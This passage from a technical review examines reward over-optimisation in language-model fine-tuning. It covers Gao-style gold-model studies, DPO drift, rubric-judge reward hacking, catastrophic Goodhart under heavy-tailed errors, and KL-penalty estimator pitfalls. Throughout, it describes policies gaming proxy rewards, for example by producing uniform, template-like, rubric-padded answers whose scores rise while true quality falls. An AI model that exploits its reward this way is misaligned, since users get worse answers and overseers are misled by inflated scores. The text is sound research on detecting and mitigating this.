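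The KL divergence at which the gold score peaks depends on the optimisation method. Best-of-n searches close to the initial policy, whereas each PPO update builds on the previous one, so KL increases much faster with PPO. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead of KL, the curves for the two methods looked much more alike, and PPO reached the higher peak.

### The same hump without a separate reward model

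*Direct alignment* methods skip the reward model and train the policy on human comparisons. The best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), rearranges the formula for the optimal penalised policy so that $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where β is again the penalty weight, equals the reward apart from a constant for each prompt. DPO adjusts the policy until this implied reward is higher for the responses people preferred.

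Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that over-optimisation occurs even without a separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven penalty weights each. As a proxy for true reward, they used the models' win rate against the summaries in the dataset, as judged by GPT-4. As KL rose, the win rate went up and then down. With weak penalties, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data.

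Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The results are good evidence that the win rate rises and then falls as the divergence grows, but only weak evidence for the logarithm in Gao's formula.

In direct alignment, model size affected how much performance fell. The 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL under the same penalties and got worse almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO hardly got worse at all. This differs from Gao's result on policy size, probably because the policy in direct alignment also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy also means a larger reward model.

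Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little the comparisons constrain the policy. Suppose there are three possible answers, A, B and C, the reference model gives A and B equal probability, and the data contain one comparison won by A and one won by B. The DPO loss depends only on the relative probabilities of A and B. A policy that splits its answers evenly between them minimises the loss, but so does one that gives C nearly all the time and A and B equally often otherwise, even though nobody has rated C. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, so probability can shift to many unrated answers like C. In a small artificial decision problem with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

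### How much drift can the preference data support?

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied the missing formula for data. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, they argue, the best attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}.$$

Their mathematical model is deliberately simple. There is a large collection of possible responses, and the true reward of each is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Any given prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of them suitable. The choice of which pairs to compare doesn't depend on the rewards or on the prompt, and the reference policy chooses without knowing the rewards. Any policy that stays within $K$ nats of the reference on average then has a gain of at most

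$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof bounds the gain twice, once by the KL budget and once by the data. The KL half uses a general inequality about changing a distribution from $Q$ to $P$:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[f]\le\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)+\log\mathbb{E}_Q\big[e^{f}\big].$$

Let $Q$ be the reference policy's distribution, $P$ the trained policy's, and $f$ the reward minus its mean, multiplied by a positive number $t$. Rewards under the reference are normally distributed, so the last term is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ gives $\Delta\le K/t+t\sigma^2/2$. This bound holds for every positive $t$ and is tightest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Mroueh's limit on reward gains has the same form.

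The data part of the bound comes from counting responses. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The data contain no information about the others, so choosing one earns the mean reward on average. Even if the comparisons gave the exact rewards, the policy could do no better than pick the best of the $2pM$ responses. The highest of $N$ draws from a normal distribution exceeds the mean by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ on average. The extra 1 in the bound accounts for the option of choosing an average response instead.

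Because of the logarithm, adding data increases the achievable reward gain slowly. If $p$ were 0.01, 300,000 comparisons would support a gain of at most 4.2σ, and ten times as many would support at most 4.7σ.

The bound doesn't determine whether exceeding the budget does any damage. In the proof that such gains are attainable, Aouad and colleagues use an ideal proxy, which scores each response at its expected true reward given the data. Every policy's average proxy reward then equals its average true reward, so extra optimisation can't lower the true reward on average. Within this model, average true reward can fall only if the proxy is overconfident about responses with little supporting data, as trained reward models often are.

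To test this empirically, the team used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 comparisons, then trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on them. They evaluated each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses per prompt, and recorded the highest average gold gain that best-of-n reached at any $n$. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, $\log M$ 99.0%, $\sqrt M$ 80.3% and $M$ 57.1%. This rules out $\sqrt M$ and $M$, but the fits for $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$ were too close to separate, and $\log M$ fitted marginally better when noise changed a third of the labels. With the larger proxies and clean labels, statistical tests favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$. The team enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the result applies to covering more prompts rather than collecting more comparisons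 per prompt.

The KL budget should grow like $\log(pM)$. With $p = 0.01$ and $M = 300{,}000$ comparisons, that is about 8 nats, and ten times as much data would raise it by only 2.3 nats. Nobody can measure $p$ for a real dataset, so the rule is more useful for adjusting a budget that already works than for setting one from scratch.

Applying these results to reinforcement learning also needs care, because the experiments never trained a policy. They used best-of-n and exponential tilting, which reweights a pool of the reference model's own responses. A KL budget based on them could therefore stop a PPO run well before true performance peaks. Even with one algorithm, the same KL can come with different amounts of damage. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes runs that replaced the reference penalty with a bonus for varied outputs. In these runs, a 2.8-billion-parameter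 model over-optimised severely at KL levels that models of 1 and 6.9 billion parameters reached without immediate collapse.

### Reinforcement learning against judges and rubrics

Many recent systems replace the trained reward model with a general language model acting as judge, often with a *rubric*, a list of criteria written for each prompt. The hump appears here too. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B using GRPO with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the policy every 20 steps on separate benchmarks. On hard medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. On research questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

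A more accurate judge can delay the fall in true performance, or prevent it for the length of a run. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model against GPT-4o-mini and against the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. At each checkpoint, they used three frontier models from different companies to check the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. On medical prompts, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. On the external benchmark HealthBench, the weak-judge policy peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the strong-judge policy was still improving when training ended. The study ran each configuration only once.

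A reward model that is more accurate on a fixed test set doesn't always produce a better policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies with an online form of DPO, in which a judge compares fresh pairs of the policy's own outputs. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed more often with the gold model on human-written stories, but judges that answered immediately produced the policy with the higher gold peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the policy's gold rating rose to 803, then fell to 501, below the 542 that a policy reached with an untrained version of the same judge. The two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. Earlier, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive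 correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained on it.

With reasoning judges, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around training step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter one around step 320, whereas Gao's two policies in 2022 peaked at a similar *KL*. The larger policy may have drifted faster and so reached a similar KL in fewer steps. Yang's and Mahmoud's teams also report their curves against steps, so their results confirm that true performance rises and then falls, but they don't test either of Gao's formulas.

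In some of Raychev and colleagues' runs, the gold rating never peaked as KL rose. In a set of runs with an immediate-answer judge, the best gold rating rose from 357 at a logged KL of 0.06 to 1,122 at 0.89. Over that range, the gold model rated stories higher as drift increased, but the logged KL values had been smoothed, so they are a poor guide to a safe limit.

### What can a gold reward model stand for?

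A gold model can score every checkpoint in the same way, and it is practical to run thousands of times. Researchers can use it to study what happens when a policy optimises an imperfect proxy for a known target. They usually make the gold model much larger than the proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this difference in size imitates the way human preferences are too complex for a finite reward model to capture fully.

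Using a gold model in place of human judgement leaves out any gap between the gold score and what people want. Gao and colleagues list best-of-n answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At $n$ = 10, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. At $n$ = 100 it was a description of a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. At $n$ = 30,000 it was a description of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, which is higher than the score for the correct answer, a sponge.

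Errors that proxy and gold share are harder to notice, because exploiting them raises both scores. In the story-writing experiments, the gold model and all the judges came from the same model family, and the judges were trained on the gold model's labels. At the gold peak of one run, 94% of the stories opened with the same line. When a different and larger judge compared peak outputs from the two kinds of training, it preferred those from immediate-answer judges about half the time (42 of 80 cases). Using real human data doesn't remove this problem. Lambert's *Over Optimization* describes a 2022 Anthropic experiment that split a preference dataset in half, trained one reward model on each half, and optimised against the first. Gains stopped carrying over to the second at about 150,000 training samples. Both halves contain the same labellers' habits, so this test would not detect a policy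 that exploited those habits.

Yang and colleagues argue that a fall in the gold score is more trustworthy than the score's absolute level. A judge that is too harsh or too generous by a constant amount shifts the whole curve but can't make it turn down. This is a good argument against fixed biases, but, as they acknowledge, it doesn't rule out errors that change with the policy's style. They therefore also examined the outputs and found increasingly uniform, template-like responses.

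Whether the judge sees the rubric can even reverse the result. Mahmoud and colleagues asked their three frontier models to compare the medical policy trained with the strong judge against the model it started from. The models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. A gold score based on the rubric would therefore have recorded this run as a success. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much longer-winded. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for including something, and under 9% was for being correct or leaving something out.

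Human judges aren't a perfect standard either. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found substantial inconsistency in human judgements on complex tasks. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead introduces a testbed that deliberately gives the judge known biases, so researchers know in advance what can be exploited. However, a planted bias may be easier to find than one nobody has thought of.

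## Does a KL penalty prevent over-optimisation?

A strong enough KL penalty always prevents over-optimisation, because it stops the policy from changing at all. To be useful, a penalty has to limit the damage more than it limits the improvement. Whether it can depends on which responses the proxy scores wrongly and by how much.

### The case for staying close

The main argument for the penalty, given by Ziegler and colleagues, is that it keeps the policy where the reward model is valid. The penalty is largest for shifts towards responses that the reference almost never gives. Raising a response's probability from 0.5% to 1% adds about 0.002 nats of KL divergence, while raising one from one in a million to 1% adds about 0.08 nats, roughly forty times as much. This is desirable if the reward model's worst errors involve strange outputs.

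Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, note that a KL penalty can produce a high-performing language model even from a flawed reward, provided the reference policy already performs well. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that the penalty significantly reduces reward hacking, which is the exploitation of flaws in the reward, but also limits how much the policy can improve.

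A KL penalty does not correct the errors in the proxy reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge", since training still maximises the same flawed reward, only over a smaller set of policies. In the three-answer example, the probability of the exploiting answer rose from 1% to 6% even at β = 1.

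### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether controlling KL can guarantee a good outcome when the reward is wrong. They write the proxy reward as

$$U=V+X,$$

where $V$ is the true utility of a response and $X$ is the reward model's error. The answer turns on how often $X$ is extreme under the reference policy. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-cx}$. If $X$ has a heavy tail and $V$ doesn't, they proved, some policies earn as much proxy reward as one likes, at a KL as close to zero as one likes, with almost no gain in true utility. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*.

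Here is an example with a Pareto distribution, a standard heavy-tailed one. Suppose the reference's responses have an average true utility of 0, and their error exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^2$ for every $x$ above 1. The average error is then 2, and so is the average proxy reward. Suppose also that the error is independent of the utility. Now pick a threshold $t$ and raise the total probability of responses with errors above $t$ from $q=1/t^2$ to $p=1/\sqrt t$. Within each of the two groups, above and below the threshold, the relative probabilities stay the same. Errors above $t$ average $2t$, so these responses add about $2t/\sqrt t=2\sqrt t$ to the average proxy reward. The cost is

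$$\mathrm{KL}=p\ln\frac pq+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

For $t$ = 10,000, this is 0.01 × ln(1,000,000) − 0.010, or 0.13 nats. The other rows follow in the same way:

| Threshold $t$ | Probability above $t$, reference | Probability above $t$, new policy | Average proxy reward | KL in nats | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | | | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 in 10⁴ | 10% | 22 | 0.60 | 0 |
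| 10,000 | 1 in 10⁸ | 1% | 202 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹² | 0.1% | 2,002 | 0.020 | 0 |
| 100,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁶ | 0.01% | 20,002 | 0.0027 | 0 |

The proxy reward rises from row to row while the KL falls, so a heavier penalty doesn't help. At β = 100, the reference scores 2 on the penalised objective, the policy with $t$ = 10,000 scores 202 − 13 = 189, and the policy in the last row scores almost exactly 20,002.

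The penalty fails here because KL divergence depends on the *logarithm* of how much likelier a response becomes, and the size of the error grows much faster than that logarithm. With an exponential tail, where the error exceeds $x$ with probability $e^{-x}$, the two grow together. Raising the probability of errors above 100 to 1% would then add about 1.0 to the reward and 0.94 nats to the KL divergence. In the Pareto case, giving large errors the same 1% probability added 200 to the reward and 0.13 nats to the divergence.

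Kwa and colleagues extended the proof to language models, where the reward depends only on the finished text. They reweighted the reference model's distribution over whole responses by score, as in the example, and defined a policy that gives each next token the probability it has, given the preceding text, in the reweighted distribution. Sampling from this policy token by token reproduces the reweighted distribution exactly. The KL divergence between the policy and the reference equals the KL divergence between their score distributions, because responses with equal scores keep their relative probabilities.

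If the utility is light-tailed, a tiny KL can change it only slightly, whether or not the error is independent of the utility. By Mroueh's limit on reward gains, 0.0027 nats can raise a sub-Gaussian utility by at most 0.07 standard deviations, and the same argument limits how far it can fall. The likely result is therefore a wasted training run rather than a ruined model. A utility that includes rare disasters would not have this protection, because its lower tail could be heavy.

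El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) separately proved a related result in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong one, where it is harmful. They show that the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal determines which applies.

### Light-tailed errors

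If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of the utility, the penalised optimum moves the policy towards high utility, whatever the errors are. It multiplies each response's probability by $e^{U/\beta} = e^{V/\beta}\,e^{X/\beta}$, in which the utility factor is separate from the error factor.

In the simple case of independent normal noise, which Gao and colleagues use in their account of Goodhart's law, weakening the penalty always increases true utility. If utility and error both have mean 0, with variances of 1 and 1/3, the optimum at penalty weight β has an average utility of $1/\beta$ and an average error of $1/(3\beta)$. Reducing β from 1 to 0.1 therefore raises average utility from 1 to 10, while the KL rises from 0.67 to 67 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that true utility grows without limit as β approaches zero if utility and error are independent and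 light-tailed and utility has no upper limit.

Neither result describes a case where a KL penalty prevents over-optimisation. If errors are heavy-tailed, over-optimisation can occur however strong the penalty is. If they are light-tailed and independent of the utility, the utility does not fall, so there is nothing for the penalty to prevent. The penalty can help in the remaining case, where errors are light-tailed but depend on the utility, as in the three-answer example, but no general guarantee covers that case.

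Kwa and colleagues show how little dependence it takes. Let the utility follow a standard normal distribution. When it lies between −1 and 1, the error is normal with variance 4, and otherwise the error is zero. The proxy is right on average at every level of utility, and its errors are light-tailed. But a proxy score above 5 almost always comes from a mediocre response with a large error, because a true utility above 5 is thousands of times rarer. Selecting for ever higher scores therefore never gets the average utility above 1. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0. It is actually 1, since a response at the top of the mediocre range needs a slightly smaller error to reach any given score.)

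They suspect that dependence of this kind explains the humps in Gao's experiments, where outputs with large errors may have had features that lowered their gold-model scores. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones they could test.

### Do reward models have heavy tails?

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences that Llama 7B-chat had written. The scores looked approximately normal, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous.

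Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so the paper also reports a search for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best sequence found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and Llama assigns it a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that used it 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in reward while adding 13 nats of KL divergence, a very small gain for that much divergence. This is evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in that model, though the search covered a tiny part of the space of sequences. A light-tailed reward also suggests, but does not prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

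Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also describe common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To test their theory, they made the tails heavy by raising the absolute value of each score to a power of 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. With a power of 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561, but the ranking of responses doesn't change. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO at β = 1 and evaluated it with a stronger "gold" reward model. Under a KL penalty, the relation between reward and divergence became unstable, and higher proxy scores no longer reliably meant higher gold scores. So the scale of a reward model's scores can affect the outcome of training even when the ranking is unchanged.

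Training may not find the policies in the theorems. In the last row of the Pareto table, the reference produces the high-scoring responses once in 10¹⁶ samples, so a training run that starts from the reference would almost certainly never sample one. GRPO also limits the influence of an extreme score, because dividing by the group's standard deviation keeps every advantage in a group of 64 below 8. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that KL and reward both grow during training than that KL shrinks to zero.

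A fixed KL limit may not prevent over-optimisation. Suppose a policy can adjust the quality of its normal responses, how often it exploits the reward model, and how extreme those exploits are. Once it has used up its KL budget, it can make the exploits more extreme only by cutting back on one of the other two changes. If the exploits already supply most of the reward, giving up some quality reduces the reward less than exploiting less often, so the policy gives up improvements in response quality first.

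A bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case. Rewards are bounded when a check gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, or when a judge scores on a fixed scale. Clipping an unbounded reward also rules out the catastrophic case, but it can introduce a new error. In Kwa and colleagues' example, a clipped reward would give a stock-trading agent no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses.

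### Penalty sweeps against a gold model

Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size at several KL penalty weights, and plotted the gold score against the KL from the initial policy. At a given KL, the gold score was the same whatever the penalty. A penalty only made the run level off earlier, which had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

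At a given KL, however, the penalised runs had higher proxy scores. The theory gives a reason to expect this, because the penalised optimum is the policy with the most proxy reward for its KL, including any reward that comes from the proxy's flaws. Since the gold score didn't rise with the proxy score, the gap between them was wider than without a penalty. Gao and colleagues therefore switched the penalty off in all their other reinforcement learning experiments.

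They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. They also could not explain why PPO's own limit on divergence at each step seemed to lead to less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty did.

A KL penalty that works like early stopping can still be useful, because it lets a run settle near a chosen KL without anyone having to stop it at the right moment. But choosing β well requires a measure of true reward, just as choosing a checkpoint does.

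*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the design with language-model judges. A large open model, GPT-OSS-120B, served as the gold judge and labelled the data for training smaller judges, which supplied the reward. When these smaller judges scored without reasoning first, every policy's gold score eventually fell while its training reward approached the maximum, and adding a KL penalty did not prevent this.

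*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports a more favourable result for the KL penalty. It compared several regularisers after tuning the strength of each. Training without regularisation usually improved only modestly on the starting model, while a KL penalty worked "decently well", though a penalty on the size of the gradient was usually better. This doesn't necessarily contradict Gao and colleagues, because a run with a penalty that acts like early stopping will beat an unpenalised run that goes on too long, even if both passed through equally good policies.

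### When the reward is a correct-answer check

Training reward can rise while performance on new problems falls, even when the reward has no obvious flaw. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems with a reward for correct final answers. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty and skips questions whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong. Training reward rose steadily, but accuracy on AIME24, a set of competition problems, peaked at 37% around step 140 and then declined.

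Huang and colleagues call this over-optimisation, using the word more broadly than Gao does. The same rule scores answers in training and in testing, so the model is failing to generalise from the training problems to new ones. By Lambert's distinction, this looks more like overfitting. The rule may be partly responsible, though, because it also rewards correct answers that the model reached by faulty reasoning, and some researchers blame the decline on such cases.

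To see whether a KL penalty could stop the decline, the team resumed training from the best checkpoint and used that checkpoint as the reference. This setup favours the penalty, because it pulls the policy towards its best-performing version. When they used the original base model as the reference instead, performance deteriorated rapidly. With the best checkpoint as the reference, accuracy held steady for a while and then fell at β = 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. At β = 1, it stayed stable but stopped improving.

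The size of the penalty relative to the reward helps to explain why small KL weights had so little effect. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, it offsets the penalty for 1,000 nats of drift at β = 0.001, 10 nats at β = 0.1, and 1 nat at β = 1.

Huang and colleagues also measured KL in both directions after 100 further steps. Raising β reduced reverse KL drastically but forward KL much less. They conclude that the policy was concentrating on a few solution patterns and abandoning others that the reference model still used. Reverse KL rises little when this happens, as in the yes/no example.

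Their remedy, also called ARMOR, drops the penalty and brings the reference's solutions back into the training data:

- For each question, the reference generates four answers. One correct answer joins the 15 that the current policy generates, and the method skips questions for which the reference finds no correct answer. This adds about 25% to the cost of generating answers.
- The update then replaces each probability in PPO's ratio with a mixture, $\alpha\pi+(1-\alpha)\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with α = 0.9375 for this model and 0.875 for a second one, Qwen3-8B-Base.

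The mixture changes the clip. With a clipping range of ε, the highest probability an update can usefully give a token becomes

$$(1+\varepsilon)\,\pi_{\text{old}}+\varepsilon\,\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}.$$

Suppose the reference gives a token a probability of 30% and the current policy has let it fall to 0.1%. With ε = 0.2, the ordinary clip lets the probability rise to 0.12% in one update. With α = 0.875, the limit is 0.98%, about eight times as high, so the policy can recover more of the lost probability in each update. The limit stays the same as the ordinary clip for tokens that the reference never produces.

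Continuing from the best DAPO checkpoints, ARMOR gave these accuracies, in per cent:

| Model | Test | Best DAPO checkpoint | After ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME24 | 37.1 | 43.0 |
| | AIME25 | 15.2 | 18.1 |
| | AMC | 69.4 | 76.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | AIME24 | 37.0 | 48.1 |
| | AIME25 | 28.1 | 34.5 |
| | AMC | 71.7 | 80.4 |

The team chose all checkpoints by their AIME24 scores, which inflates the results on that test, but scores on the other two tests also improved. Scores on two tests of general knowledge and science rose by 2 to 6 points. The gains were much smaller with a different training algorithm called QAE. The maths average rose by 1.7 points, and scores on both general tests fell slightly.

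Both parts of the method contributed. Adding reference answers alone kept training stable, but accuracy levelled off at a lower level. Using only the mixture raised peak accuracy on AIME24 above 40%, but accuracy then fell as before. ARMOR also recovered a checkpoint that had already declined, though it did better when started from the peak. The results depended on moving the reference forward during training, and the team set a different schedule by hand for each model.

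### The estimator changes the gradient

All these experiments test a penalty as somebody implemented it, and common implementations don't follow the gradient of reverse KL. The KL estimators $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$ were designed to *measure* divergence. Using one to *train* requires the gradient of its average, which has two parts:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[k(y)]=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla k(y)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[k(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big].$$

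Adjusting the policy changes the value of $k$ for each response, which gives the left-hand part, and how often each response occurs, which gives the right-hand part. If the estimator is in the loss, as in GRPO, the software differentiates $k$ on samples it has already drawn, so it computes only the left-hand part. If the estimator is in the reward, the algorithm treats $k$ as a fixed number and computes only the right-hand part.

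In the yes/no example, the reference outputs "yes" half the time and the policy 99% of the time. The table gives the average slope of the penalty with respect to the probability of "yes", as the training algorithm would compute it. A positive slope pushes the policy back towards the reference.

| Estimator and placement | Slope | What the update follows |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | 4.6 | Reverse KL |
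| $k_2$ in the loss | 4.6 | Reverse KL |
| $k_1$ in the loss | 0 | Nothing, on average |
| $k_3$ in the loss | 49.5 | Forward KL |
| $k_3$ in the reward | −44.9 | Reverse KL minus forward KL |

With $k_1$ in the loss, the gradients from "yes" and "no" samples cancel on average, leaving only noise. With $k_3$ in the reward, the penalty pushes the policy further from the reference. A "no" has a $k_3$ value of 45, so the algorithm penalises it heavily and makes it even rarer, although the reference model answers "no" half the time.

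The estimator $k_2$ gives a biased estimate of KL but an unbiased gradient. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) both derive this result, and the latter adds that the gradient becomes biased when the samples come from an older policy. A KL term in the loss treats each token separately, so its gradient doesn't account for how an early token can lead to larger drift later in the response. Putting $k_1$ in the reward and summing it over the whole response includes that effect in the gradient.

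Shah and colleagues tested $k_1$ and $k_3$ in both the reward and the loss by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the MATH problems, with KL weights from 0.05 to 1. Runs with $k_3$ in the reward collapsed partly or completely at every weight. With $k_1$ in the loss, some runs became unstable, and all the Qwen runs collapsed when they made four updates per batch instead of one. Runs with $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss were stable.

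Putting $k_1$ in the reward gave better models than GRPO's usual $k_3$ in the loss. At β = 0.05, Qwen scored 64.0% on held-out maths problems with $k_1$ in the reward and 61.3% with $k_3$ in the loss. On college physics, which it hadn't trained on, it scored 50.8% and 42.9% respectively. Qwen's relative gains averaged 19% on unfamiliar subjects and 6% on maths, while Llama's averaged 4% and 16%. Putting either estimator in both the reward and the loss restores the correct gradient, and in a shorter comparison on Qwen this also beat $k_3$ in the loss alone.

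Some of that advantage may come from the strength of the penalty, which can differ between the two methods at the same β. In the yes/no example, the penalty from $k_3$ in the loss is ten times as strong as that from $k_1$ in the reward, and Shah and colleagues found that lower weights gave higher accuracy. Their experiments also measure stability and accuracy under a correct-answer reward, so they don't show whether a correct gradient would have changed Gao's curves.

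The estimators also complicate ARMOR's explanation. Huang and colleagues' main runs used $k_3$ in the loss, so at each token the updates followed something close to forward KL. When they repeated the experiment with $k_2$, which follows reverse KL, small weights again only delayed the decline and β = 1 again stopped progress. The failure occurred with both estimators, so it is hard to attribute to the direction of the KL alone. Both versions applied the penalty only to text the policy had generated. A true forward KL over whole responses would average over the reference's own solutions, which ARMOR's added answers supply.

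### How developers set β

For reasoning models trained on checkable answers, several developers have made the penalty very small or dropped it. DeepSeek-R1 (2025) used β = 0.001, according to Huang and colleagues. DAPO removed the term. Open-Reasoner-Zero (2025) improved reasoning with ordinary PPO, rule-based rewards and no KL regularisation, according to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Lambert describes 2026 recipes that also omit the reference penalty.

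A reward that checks answers gives the policy no learned model to exploit, which removes one of the main reasons for a KL penalty. Large improvements in reasoning may also require large changes in behaviour, which the penalty discourages. Successes without the penalty in this setting are much weaker evidence about training against a learned reward model. Liu and colleagues trained against learned judges and left the penalty out by default because it hadn't improved their results. Their unpenalised policies over-optimised badly, so leaving it out was reasonable only because including it hadn't solved the problem either.

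Training stability is the better-supported reason to keep a small penalty. Large training systems often generate samples with an outdated copy of the policy to keep hardware busy. When Shah and colleagues let that copy fall up to ten updates behind, runs without a penalty became unstable. A penalty weight of only 0.005 kept them stable, either with the $k_1$ estimator in the reward or with $k_3$ in the loss.

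*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to practical problems in RL fine-tuning, says that nearly every GRPO implementation gets the estimator wrong, and recommends moving the KL term from the loss to the reward. That advice is sound for $k_1$, but moving GRPO's existing $k_3$ term without changing the estimator produces the arrangement that collapsed at every weight. The guide also recommends recording the estimator and its placement with each run. A reported β means little without them, since in the yes/no example the same β gives anything from a strong pull towards the reference to a strong push away from it.

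## How does a drifting run become unstable or lose skills?

Some of the runs described so far got worse while their reward kept rising, and others broke down altogether. Researchers often call both "collapse", and they use the same word when a policy stops varying its outputs or loses abilities it had before training. A rising KL curve can accompany all of these failures, so it can't tell them apart. Other measurements can:

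| Failure | Training reward | Held-out score on the trained task | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-optimisation | Keeps rising | Stalls or falls | KL keeps climbing |
| Entropy collapse | Levels off | Levels off | Responses to the same prompt become nearly identical |
| Numerical collapse | Falls sharply | Falls sharply | Sampling and training software disagree more about token probabilities |
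| Forgetting | Usually normal | Usually normal | Scores on other tasks fall |

### Over-optimisation in a smooth run

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) catalogues failed training runs and their warning signs. Its entry on "reference drift" describes over-optimisation in which task reward rises steadily and KL from the reference climbs without limit, while a held-out score falls, typically over steps 100 to 300. Verma blames a penalty that is too weak and recommends a β of at least 0.001. The decline that ARMOR was designed to fix began around step 140, within Verma's range of steps, but a β of 0.001 only delayed it.

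The step range is a rule of thumb. Verma worked with one or a few GPUs and often a single random seed. This entry, unlike several nearby ones, also isn't tied to a named run. The timing depends on the learning rate and batch size too.

The book's best-documented case is a 4-billion-parameter search agent. Its reward was the sum of a score for the answer and a score for basing the answer on retrieved text, minus penalties for excessive, repeated or malformed searches. The agent could earn the retrieval score and avoid the penalties even when its answer was wrong. At step 500, its answers exactly matched the correct ones about 26.8% of the time. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9%. At step 1,302, the responses reached the length limit and the run collapsed. Verma doubled the limit, but it collapsed again at step 1,416.

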